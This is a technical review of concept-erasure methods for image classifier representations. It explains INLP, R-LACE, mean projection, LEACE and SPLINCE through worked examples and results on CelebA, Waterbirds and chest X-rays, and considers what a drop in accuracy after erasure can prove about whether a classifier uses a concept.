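# Concept erasure applied to image classifier representations

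## What concept erasure is meant to show about an image classifier

Concept erasure methods edit the numbers a neural network computes internally for an input to remove a chosen property, or concept, from them. For an image classifier, the concept can be the gender of the person in a photograph, a pair of glasses, the background, or the object class itself. Researchers use erasure for fairness and privacy, and also to test how a classifier works. They remove the concept from the internal numbers and run classification on what is left. If accuracy drops, they take this as a sign that the classifier had relied on the concept. Concept erasure has a different aim in text-to-image generators, where it stops a model from drawing a given object or style, as in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026). Erasing a concept from a classifier's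 representations also differs from machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a network's weights.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect 14 conditions, including fluid around the lungs, on 76,205 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. The training labels did not include the patients' sex. The researchers then froze the network, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict sex. The new layer reached an AUROC above 0.90. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) This result does not establish whether the network uses a patient's sex when it detects disease.

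An image classifier has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns an image x into a vector h(x), called its representation or embedding, which has 1,024 numbers in the X-ray network. The head uses the representation to compute a score for each class, often with a single linear layer that takes a weighted sum of the numbers. Researchers can also split the network at an earlier layer, in which case the head includes every layer after the split. A probe is a small classifier trained afterwards on frozen representations to predict a concept, like the new last layer for sex. A concept is decodable if some probe can predict it from the representation, and it is used if it affects the output of the original network.

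A probe can decode a concept that the classifier's head doesn't use, because the probe has its own weights. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, (a, b), with a head that scores disease as a + b and a probe that scores sex as a − b. Both scores depend on both numbers, but (3, 1) and (1, 3) get the same disease score, 4, and opposite sex scores, 2 and −2.

The X-ray experiments suggest that real networks can be in a similar position. Glocker and colleagues also tested an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Although this encoder had never processed an X-ray, a probe on it predicted sex with an AUROC above 0.90, as did a probe on an encoder trained only on male patients. For race, the probe distinguished White patients from the rest with an AUROC of 0.78 on the disease network, 0.77 on the ImageNet encoder and 0.70 on an encoder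 with random weights. Much of what the probe finds is therefore already in the pixels and survives almost any transformation of them. Glocker and colleagues conclude that decodability is necessary for use but not sufficient.

Decodability is still worth considering. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained disease classifiers with many different settings and compared how well a probe predicted a demographic attribute with how much error rates differed between demographic groups. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in models that predict whether a scan has no findings and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung. However, a training choice that raised both quantities would produce the same pattern. A hospital also can't use a correlation across models to determine whether the one network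 it has bought uses sex. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

It is also unclear what a probe for "gender" detects, because it learns from labels and picks up anything that correlates with them. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that just three numbers, the average red, green and blue values of a picture, predict the labelled gender in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, with an AUROC of 0.58. A classifier still reaches 0.71 when a rectangle completely covers the person. A concept in this field is therefore a labelled property of the image, and erasing it may also remove a good deal of information about the scenery.

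### The amnesic argument

Erasure goes further than probing because it intervenes on the representation. Write c for the head, so that the classifier's output is c(h(x)), and r for an eraser, a function that takes a representation and returns an edited one. The argument runs:

1. A probe can predict the concept from h(x).
2. No probe can predict the concept from r(h(x)).
3. Apart from the concept, r(h(x)) keeps everything in h(x) that the task needs.
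4. Classification is less accurate from r(h(x)) than from h(x).
5. So the classifier used the concept.

Researchers call the procedure amnesic probing. Premise 1 is checked first, because without it there is nothing to remove, and premise 4 is measured. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to establish. When accuracy falls, the main worry is premise 3, because losing information other than the concept could have caused the fall. When accuracy holds steady, researchers conclude that the classifier did not use the concept. That conclusion depends on premise 2, because the head may still be using what remains of the concept after erasure.

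What counts as removal? Most of the erasers in this literature aim at a limited standard, linear guardedness. As *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced one of the main erasers, defines it, a representation linearly guards a concept when no linear classifier can predict the concept with lower expected loss than a constant guess, whatever convex loss one picks. The paper proves that this is equivalent to zero covariance between representation and concept. For a concept z with two values, the condition is

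E[r(h(x)) | z = 1] = E[r(h(x)) | z = 0].

The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average representation. Once two groups have the same average representation, every linear score has the same average in both, and a linear classifier predicts the group no better with the representation than without it. A nonlinear probe may still detect a difference.

The argument comes from work on language. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased one grammatical property at a time from the representations of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and passed the result to BERT's own word-prediction layer. On text with no words masked, erasing a coarse part-of-speech label (noun, verb and so on) cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. A linear probe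 could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this property slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure harmed word prediction. This is the best evidence from the original work that how well a property can be decoded from a trained network need not match how much the network uses it, and the comparison takes little compute.

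The argument isn't specific to words, and Elazar and colleagues note that the data points could be images. In *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance of Target Task in Self-supervised Learning?*, Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues (2022) applied the method to images. Their concepts were 50 "visual words", clusters of similar image patches such as grass or fur, and their task was ImageNet classification. Like the BERT study, they erased concepts with INLP, which trains linear probes one after another and projects out the directions they find. They also departed from that study in one way that changes what the result means.

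### Fixed heads and retrained heads

Elazar and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy with a fixed head, applying the original c unchanged to the erased representations. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues used a retrained head. Their encoders had learned from images without class labels and had no class head, so the team trained one head on the original representations and another on the erased ones, then compared their accuracy.

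Suppose a bird classifier's head gives most of its weight to the background, although the bird's shape is also decodable from the representation. If a researcher erases the background and keeps the head fixed, accuracy falls, which correctly reflects this network's reliance on the background. A new head trained on the erased representations can give more weight to the shape and may lose almost no accuracy. A researcher who saw only the second result could wrongly conclude that the network never used the background. If accuracy falls sharply even with a retrained head, the erased representation no longer holds enough information for the task, at least for a head of that type, but this doesn't show what information any earlier head used.

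The fixed head fits the definition of use better, because that definition concerns the original network. However, erased representations may be unlike anything the head received in training, and part of the fall in performance may come from that mismatch. If the head is linear and w is the weight vector for a class, erasure changes that class's score by w · (r(h(x)) − h(x)), so an edit orthogonal to every class's weight vector changes no prediction. In the two-number example, removing the a − b direction turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), and the disease score, a + b, stays at 4. If the head had scored disease by a alone, the score would have dropped from 3 to 2.

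Accuracy can also fail to show that a classifier uses a concept. If erasing the concept corrects as many predictions as it spoils, accuracy stays the same even though the outputs change. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues also measured how much erasure changed BERT's whole probability distribution over words. This comparison makes most sense when the prediction head stays the same.

### CLIP, CelebA and Waterbirds

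Many vision experiments use CLIP, a model that classifies images without a conventional classification head. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of an image and its own text, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify an image, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", encodes it, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without training on any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images.

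Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier on embeddings scaled to length one, with weights from the text encoder. This is convenient for erasure because every set of class names yields a fixed head that wasn't fitted to the dataset under study, and the experimenter can edit the image embeddings without changing the text embeddings. Since cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, the edit affects a prediction only by changing the direction of the image embedding.

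Two datasets recur in these experiments. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "Male", "Smiling" and "Eyeglasses"; *MANCE* (2026), a study of a newer eraser, takes each of the 40 in turn as the concept to erase. A common task on CelebA is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the attribute that a classifier should not need. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used that task and built the other dataset, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water or land. In the training set 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The group sizes, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023)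 lists them, are very uneven:

| Dataset | Class | Attribute | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | landbird | water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | not blond | male | 66,874 | 7,535 |
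| CelebA | blond | female | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond | male | 1,387 | 180 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on both datasets in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds it classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average (weighting the groups by their share of the training set) and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Gaps this large suggest that the network relies on the background in Waterbirds and on gender in CelebA. Because this evidence comes from the network's outputs alone, without any erasure, it gives some independent reason to expect a particular answer from the amnesic argument, which makes the two datasets useful for testing it.

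### Three threats to the argument

The first threat is nonlinear recoverability, which means that an eraser can achieve linear guardedness but remove the concept incompletely, so that a nonlinear probe still predicts it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, then test erased image embeddings with nonlinear attackers. The threat matters most when the part of the network above the cut is also nonlinear.

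Premise 3 fails if erasure also removes information other than the concept. Any edit to a representation may hurt performance, which is why the BERT study included random directions as a control.

The last threat is that the concept may correlate with the class, which would be a problem even with a perfect eraser. In the CelebA training set, 94% of the blond people are women, so removing gender is likely to remove some evidence of hair colour too, whether or not the head used gender. For the same reason, *MANCE* describes erasing "Male" while preserving the attributes most correlated with it as hard. Balancing the labels may not solve this. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained an object classifier on COCO images chosen so that objects appeared about equally often with men and with women. A second network could still predict gender from the classifier's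 outputs 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. They suspect the cause is unlabelled things in the images that correlate with gender, such as children in cooking scenes.

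## How the linear erasure methods work

The five main linear erasers in this literature are INLP, R-LACE, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE. From here on, x denotes the representation rather than the image. Each eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where the matrix P and the vector b are the same for every representation. In all five methods, P is a projection, which means that it flattens the space along one or more directions and that applying it a second time changes nothing. The kernel of P is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and its range is the set of vectors it can produce. The methods differ in how they choose the kernel and the range.

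A representation of just two numbers is enough to compare them. Suppose that the class y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the concept z is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Each takes both values equally often, and they agree in 80% of images, so E[yz] = 0.6. Let x1 = y + noise and x2 = z + noise, where the two noises are independent and have variance 1. The average representation is then (0.6, 1) for images with water and (−0.6, −1) for images with land, and the covariance with the concept is

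s = Cov(x, z) = (0.6, 1).

The first number contains only the class and noise, yet it covaries with the background because most waterbirds are on water. Both numbers have variance 2, and their covariance is 0.6, so the covariance matrix of x is Σ = [[2, 0.6], [0.6, 2]].

### INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, for text representations. It works in rounds:

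1. Train a linear probe to predict z from the current representations. Let w be its weight vector.
2. Project the representations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that score zero under w. This replaces x with x − (w·x / w·w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the result. Stop if it does no better than always guessing the most common label, and otherwise return to step 2 with the new w.

After step 2, the old probe gives every image the same score. The new probe's weight vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the rounds are equivalent to a single projection. A round removes one direction if the concept has two values, and up to k directions if it has k values, because the probe then has k weight vectors. The paper also describes a variant that trains each round's probe on examples from a single class, which makes the concept harder to predict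 within classes as well as overall.

In the bird example, a least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹s, which is the direction (0.6, 1.64). Its score has a correlation of 0.74 with the background. Removing this direction leaves a line along (1.64, −0.6), and an image's position on that line still has a correlation of 0.17 with the background. A second round removes the line too, which erases all the remaining information, including both the background and the kind of bird.

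The second round was necessary because the probe's direction, (0.6, 1.64), differs from the direction between the group averages, (0.6, 1). A good probe gives more weight to numbers with a clear signal and little to those that add nothing to the others, whereas linear guardedness depends only on the group averages. Each round therefore removes part of the difference between the averages and leaves some for the next probe. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) use this mismatch in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* to prove that INLP with a least-squares probe can remove more directions than necessary.

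*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem for support vector machines, the probes that INLP often uses. Such a probe is trained to leave the widest gap between the two groups, so the points near the boundary determine its direction. Points deep inside a group have little or no influence on that direction, although they make up much of the group's average.

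INLP can take many rounds in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Null It Out* used 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, which lowered a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. It used 300 probes for BERT's representations of short biographies. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) ran INLP on two language models until the probe reached chance, and found between 18 and 36 directions for each concept, such as refusing a request or using emoji. In *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face-recognition embeddings, a linear gender probe scored 65.1% before INLP and 49.5% after 20 rounds.

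*Null It Out* concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions in word vectors. R-LACE, a later method, found a single direction in the same vectors, and removing it reduced the accuracy of linear probes to almost 50%. The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor measure of how much of a representation a concept takes up.

The extra directions are a serious drawback for amnesic probing, because each may carry information that the task needs. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17.

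### R-LACE

R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, fixes the number of directions k in advance and searches for all of them together. Ravfogel and colleagues set the search up as a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P:

min over θ, max over P: Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

Here ℓ is the predictor's loss on image n, usually the logistic loss, and P ranges over the orthogonal projections that remove k directions. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to lower the loss and the projection to raise it. INLP, by contrast, trains the best predictor for the current data and removes its direction, without checking whether removing another direction would have worsened prediction more.

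With squared loss the game has an exact solution for a single numerical concept: remove the covariance direction s. With logistic loss there is no formula, and the search runs into a difficulty. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, so a gradient step on P leads out of the permitted set. R-LACE therefore enlarges the set to include all such averages. These are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, a set known as the Fantope. The algorithm alternates between three steps:

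1. Hold P fixed and take gradient steps on θ that lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P that raises the loss.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix in the Fantope, by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and clipping them to between 0 and 1.

At the end, the algorithm turns P back into a true projection by discarding the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

This procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and the loss did not settle smoothly in the paper's experiments. The team therefore paused regularly to train a predictor to convergence against the current P, and stopped once that predictor did no better than guessing the majority class on development data. Because the evidence that an R-LACE projection works comes from this test, a researcher who uses one on new embeddings has to repeat it.

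The results on text were strong. The researchers compressed BERT's representations of biographies to 300 dimensions, erased gender from them, and trained a new linear head to predict each person's profession.

| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |
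| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. Removing one direction with R-LACE had about the same effect on gender prediction as removing about 100 with INLP, and it barely lowered profession accuracy. When each method removed 100 directions, a third of the dimensions, profession accuracy fell by 7.2 points with INLP and only 1.9 with R-LACE. Since the number of directions was the same, much of INLP's loss must come from which directions it chose.

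Ravfogel and colleagues also tested R-LACE on images. They shrank CelebA photographs to 50 by 50 greyscale pixels and used the 2,500 pixel values as the representation, without a neural network. The concepts were "glasses", "smile", "mustache", "beard", "bald" and "hat". For each concept, removing a single direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to within 1% of majority accuracy.

Because the representation is the image itself, the edits are visible. Erasing "smile" blurred the area around the mouth, and erasing "glasses" added something like dark glasses to every face. The second result makes sense because erasure aims to make faces with and without glasses indistinguishable, and adding glasses to every face achieves this as effectively as removing them.

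The experiment shows that the method acts on sensible parts of an image, but it is weak evidence about image classifiers because no encoder produced these vectors and the team did not measure the effect on any other task. Majority accuracy is also a lenient standard for a rare attribute such as baldness. A classifier that always predicts "not bald" is nearly always right, so a probe could still rank bald faces above others and be no more accurate than that classifier.

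### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found a suitable direction without a game or a probe. Their mean projection takes the difference between the average representations of the two groups,

w = E[x | z = 1] − E[x | z = −1],

and removes it: r(x) = x − (w·x / w·w) w. The two groups then have the same average. For a concept with n values, the method removes n − 1 such differences.

For a concept with two values, w always points in the same direction as s, the covariance of x with z. Mean projection therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly, on the data used to compute the averages, and it coincides with the squared-loss solution of the R-LACE game when the data are centred. In the bird example its matrix is

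[[0.735, −0.441], [−0.441, 0.265]],

which sends (0.6, 1) to zero. One dimension remains, and unlike INLP after its second round, it still carries information about the bird.

On GloVe vectors with two gender labels, a single mean projection lowered probe accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), it changed 8 and INLP changed 43.

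In one experiment on word vectors, INLP's later rounds had much the same effect as deleting random directions. Over 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489, but most of the rise came when the gender probe was already close to chance. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised the correlation to 0.478 on average.

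Mean projection has a weakness in that it is sensitive to outliers. Suppose that only one axis matters after erasure. Of 100 images in the first group, 99 sit at 0 and one sits at 100, while all 100 images in the second group sit at 1. Both averages equal 1, so the representation linearly guards the concept, but a threshold at 0.5 still sorts 199 of the 200 images correctly. Training with the logistic loss would not find this threshold, because the penalty for the outlier outweighs the gain on the other 199 images.

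This gap in the definition of linear guardedness affects every eraser that relies on equal averages. *Null It Out* had defined guarding by accuracy, so that no linear classifier may beat the majority guess. The later definition uses expected convex loss, which makes exact theorems possible but does not rule out a threshold like the one above. He et al. similarly note that, as measured by AUROC, a linear score can still be informative about an image's group when the group averages are equal. Haghighatkhah et al. propose replacing the mean with a Tukey median, a centre point that outliers barely move. This gives a guarantee about misclassifications, but computing the median in hundreds of dimensions takes so much computation that they recommend the mean in practice.

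### LEACE

Mean projection picks the right direction to delete but changes the representation more than guardedness requires. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest edit that achieves guardedness. It is based on the theorem that linear guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the concept.

The proof is short for the logistic loss. Code z as 0 or 1 and let p be the share of images with z = 1. The best constant guess assigns every image the probability p. Now add a weight vector θ to this constant classifier, starting from θ = 0. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to θ at that point is

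E[(p − z) x] = −Cov(x, z).

If the covariance between the representation and the concept label isn't zero, a small step against the gradient from the best constant guess lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats that guess. If the covariance is zero, the gradient at the best constant guess is also zero. Because the loss is convex, that guess is a global minimum, and no linear classifier does better. *LEACE* proves this equivalence for convex losses in general and for concepts with more than two values.

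The covariance after an edit is Cov(Px + b, z) = Ps, so guardedness requires only that P send s to zero. Many matrices do this. LEACE chooses the one that moves the representations least:

minimise E‖Px + b − x‖² subject to Cov(Px + b, z) = 0.

The solution needs no iterative search. Let μ be the average representation and W = Σ^(−1/2) the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the direction Ws, and W⁺ the matrix that undoes the whitening. Then

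r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

In words, LEACE proceeds as follows:

1. Centre the representation and whiten it.
2. Find the part that lies along the whitened concept direction, Ws.
3. Undo the whitening on that part, and subtract it from the original representation.

A concept with two values allows a simpler form, P = I − s aᵀ, with a = Σ⁻¹s / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s). In the bird example, Σ⁻¹s = (0.6, 1.64)/3.64 and sᵀΣ⁻¹s = 2/3.64, so a = (0.3, 0.82). The outer product s aᵀ is [[0.18, 0.492], [0.3, 0.82]], and subtracting it from the identity gives the LEACE matrix

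P = [[0.82, −0.492], [−0.3, 0.18]].

Multiplying s = (0.6, 1) by the erasure matrix gives 0.82 × 0.6 − 0.492 = 0 for the first row and −0.3 × 0.6 + 0.18 = 0 for the second, so the edited representation has no covariance with the background.

The vector a points in the direction (0.6, 1.64), the same direction that INLP's first probe found. All three methods subtract a multiple of a direction vector from x. INLP uses the probe's weights for both the amount and the direction, mean projection uses the difference of averages for both, and LEACE uses the probe's weights for the amount and the difference of averages for the direction.

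LEACE moves each centred representation x by (a·x) s. Guardedness requires a·s = 1, and the mixed choice gives the smallest edit because its a gives a·x the lowest variance of any vector that meets this requirement. In the example, the average squared movement is 2.48 for LEACE and 2.53 for mean projection. The difference is small because both numbers have the same variance. The two methods make the same edit when s is an eigenvector of Σ, and the difference can be much larger when s mixes directions with very different variances. The LEACE edit is oblique, meaning that it doesn't move points at right angles to the surface on which they land.

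LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. Its guarantee, as He and colleagues stress, covers the data used to fit the eraser and does not automatically extend to new images, whose averages differ slightly. They add that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on the fitting data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 there by construction, so checking the erasure on new data requires a probe with held-out images.

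In the variant described in EleutherAI's blog post *oracle leace*, the edit can use each image's concept label as well as its representation. For a two-valued concept, it shifts every representation in a group by the same amount, so that both group averages equal the overall average. This preserves differences within each group, but the method requires the label of every image it edits, including test images. EleutherAI's *free form leace* derives the smallest edit among all functions of the representation, not just matrices. He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, a variant that equalises the group averages within each class.

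### Concept scrubbing

An eraser acts at one point in a network, so later nonlinear layers may recover the concept from any nonlinear information about it that remains. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer.

The order of the steps matters. Editing one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so erasers fitted to the original network no longer match the data they receive. Scrubbing fits them in sequence:

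1. Fit a LEACE eraser to the representations entering the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run the first layer on the edited representations.
3. Fit a new eraser to the output, apply it, and pass the result to the next layer.
4. Continue to the last layer, and keep all the erasers for use on new inputs.

The procedure suits any network built as a stack of layers, although the paper tested it on language models. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models made their predictions much worse, and did far more damage than removing random directions. INLP would be a poor choice here because removing dozens or hundreds of dimensions at every layer would soon leave little of the representation. Even with LEACE, small edits can add up over many layers. A drop in accuracy after scrubbing also doesn't show at which layer the network used the concept.

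### SPLINCE

LEACE does not use the task labels. In the bird example, the covariance of x with the class is t = Cov(x, y) = (1, 0.6). Erasing the background with the LEACE matrix changes it to (0.525, −0.192), so the linear signal for the kind of bird shrinks and changes direction.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint to prevent this. Their method, SPLINCE, minimises the same average squared movement as LEACE, subject to

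Ps = 0 and Pt = t.

The first condition puts the concept direction in the kernel, as in LEACE. The second puts the task direction in the range and leaves it unchanged. For centred data the solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW,

where W is again the whitening matrix. The columns of U span all whitened directions orthogonal to the concept direction Ws. The columns of V span the whitened task direction Wt, together with every direction orthogonal to both Ws and Wt. Replacing V with U turns the formula into LEACE.

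Both methods whiten the data and then project each point onto a hyperplane by moving it along Ws, the whitened concept direction. LEACE uses the hyperplane orthogonal to Ws, which minimizes the mean squared distance the whitened points move. SPLINCE tilts the hyperplane to contain Wt, the whitened task direction, so points along Wt do not move. The two methods give the same result if Ws and Wt are orthogonal, but s and t being orthogonal before whitening does not guarantee this.

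If the whitened concept and task directions coincide, no matrix can delete one and preserve the other, so the theorem excludes this case. If they nearly coincide, UᵀV is close to having no inverse, and the tilt can make the edit move points a long way. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint takes priority over keeping the edit small, and that the method sometimes fails in a network's middle layers. They also lack a theory of when preserving the covariance should improve performance. They prove that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a new linear head is trained without regularisation, so the choice between them matters mainly for a fixed head.

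A small experiment on CelebA pixels shows the effect of the second constraint. It used 10,000 photographs in which the labels for smiling and wearing glasses agreed 90% of the time, and applied SPLINCE to erase smiling while preserving glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them, which strengthened the visible evidence for the task label and compensated for what the erasure removed. This helps if the goal is a fair and accurate classifier, but it complicates the results of amnesic probing, because the amplified evidence may keep accuracy steady.

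For a concept with two values, the five methods compare as follows:

| Method | Directions removed | Guarantee | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | one per round, often dozens | none in advance; stops when a probe reaches chance | concept | one trained probe per round |
| R-LACE | k, set in advance; one sufficed in the tests above | none in advance; checked with a trained predictor | concept | many gradient steps, with an eigendecomposition at each update of P |
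| Mean projection | one | linear guardedness on the fitting data | concept | two averages |
| LEACE | one | linear guardedness on the fitting data, with the smallest average squared change of any affine edit | concept | averages, a covariance matrix and one matrix decomposition |
| SPLINCE | one | linear guardedness and unchanged covariance with the task on the fitting data, with the smallest change that allows both | concept and class | slightly more than LEACE |

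## What theory says a fall in accuracy can prove

When only a linear head follows the eraser, researchers can use algebra to work out much of what a fall in accuracy can mean. The answer depends on whether they retrain the head.

### A retrained head measures what is left

Theorem 2 of Holstege and colleagues shows that if two projections have the same kernel but different ranges, new linear heads trained on their respective erased representations make identical predictions for every image. The theorem assumes that the model combines weights and representation only through their inner product, as linear and logistic regression do. It also assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum and includes no penalty on the size of the weights.

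The proof has four steps:

1. If A sends two representations to the same point, their difference lies in the kernel, so B also sends them to a single point.
2. A linear map F therefore turns Ax into Bx for every x. The same reasoning with A and B swapped shows that F has an inverse.
3. For any weights θ on the first set, the weights F⁻ᵀθ give the same scores on the second, because (F Ax)·(F⁻ᵀθ) = Ax·θ.
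4. Both heads can thus reach the same scores and the same lowest loss. Since the minimum is unique, training leads both to the same predictions.

For a concept with two values, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the same kernel, the line spanned by s = Cov(x, z). They therefore lead to the same predictions when the classifier head is retrained without regularisation. INLP and R-LACE can remove other directions, so this theorem does not guarantee that their predictions match LEACE's.

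The theorem does not involve the original head's weights. Two classifiers that share an encoder therefore get the same accuracy after erasure and retraining, even if only one of the original heads relied on the background.

Experiments on text show that fixed and retrained heads can give different results. Holstege and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and predicted which of 28 professions each described. With the original head, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.4% after mean projection, but only to 81.1% after LEACE or SPLINCE. With retrained heads, all three erasers gave between 81.5% and 81.6%, about the same as without erasure. A new linear head recovered mean projection's three-point loss, so the loss came from a mismatch between the edited representations and the old weights. Holstege and colleagues regularised the retrained heads, so the theorem did not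 guarantee that the erasers would agree. In a related experiment, the differences between erasers vanished as the regularisation penalty weakened.

The same caution about regularisation applies to image experiments. If a linear head can separate the training classes perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum and the theorem does not apply. This often happens when there are more dimensions than images. The prediction still held closely on chest X-rays, where He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

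A retrained head can also undo an edit completely. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studies a filter that shrinks some directions in a language model's activations without deleting any. A new linear classifier can compensate by enlarging its weights. Across three models and seven target properties, its balanced accuracy was 89.3% before and after the filter, whereas removing one direction with LEACE lowered it to 66.3%. The original network, with its weights unchanged, may behave quite differently after the filter.

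The new head may even use information that the old head did not use, in directions orthogonal to all of the old head's weight vectors. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, studied how to delete whole classes from the features that an image service releases. They had to remove these unused directions too, because otherwise new classifiers recognised the deleted classes from them.

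Accuracy after retraining also depends on the type of classifier. He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray embeddings and trained new classifiers to detect pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. The AUROC of a linear classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the evidence for the disease was still in the embeddings, but the linear classifier could not use it.

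### A fixed linear head responds to covariance

For a fixed head, the main result follows from the LEACE formula in two lines. It is a derivation made here, not a published theorem. For a two-valued concept, LEACE subtracts (a·(x − μ)) s from x, where μ is the average representation and a is the vector defined earlier. A head with weights w then changes its score by

w·r(x) − w·x = −(w·s) a·(x − μ) = −Cov(w·x, z) a·(x − μ).

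The second step holds because w·Cov(x, z) = Cov(w·x, z). The factor a·(x − μ) varies from image to image but does not depend on the head. LEACE therefore changes the scores if they have any covariance with the concept, whatever its source, and otherwise leaves every image's score unchanged.

With several classes, the prediction depends on which score is highest, so the relevant covariance is between the concept and the difference of two class scores. This also holds for CLIP, because rescaling an embedding does not change the order of its class scores.

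The result extends to mean projection and SPLINCE, which also subtract a multiple of s and so change the score by the same covariance times a different factor. Every eraser that achieves linear guardedness must change any linear score that covaries with the concept, because no linear score can covary with it afterwards. The formula in *LEACE* for the oracle version, which also uses each image's concept label, implies a score change of −Cov(w·x, z)(z − E[z])/Var(z), which is also proportional to the covariance.

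An awkward consequence is that nobody needs an eraser to find out whether a linear head's scores will change. The covariance requires only the classifier's scores and the concept labels. A simple formula also gives the size of the effect: the average squared change, as a share of the score's variance, is

(correlation of the score with z)² / (correlation of the best linear probe with z)².

If the head's score predicts the concept as well as the best probe does, LEACE makes the score constant. This can happen even when the score and the probe both correlate only weakly with the concept.

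He and colleagues separate two sources of the covariance, for embeddings in general. Within a class, the score may differ between images with and without the concept. The score also differs between classes, as it should, and this alone creates covariance if one class has the concept more often. Only the first source suggests that the head responds to something beyond the class, but LEACE removes their sum. He and colleagues also prove that when class and concept are correlated, any informative linear class score computed from a guarded representation must depend on the concept within classes.

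### A head that never reads the background

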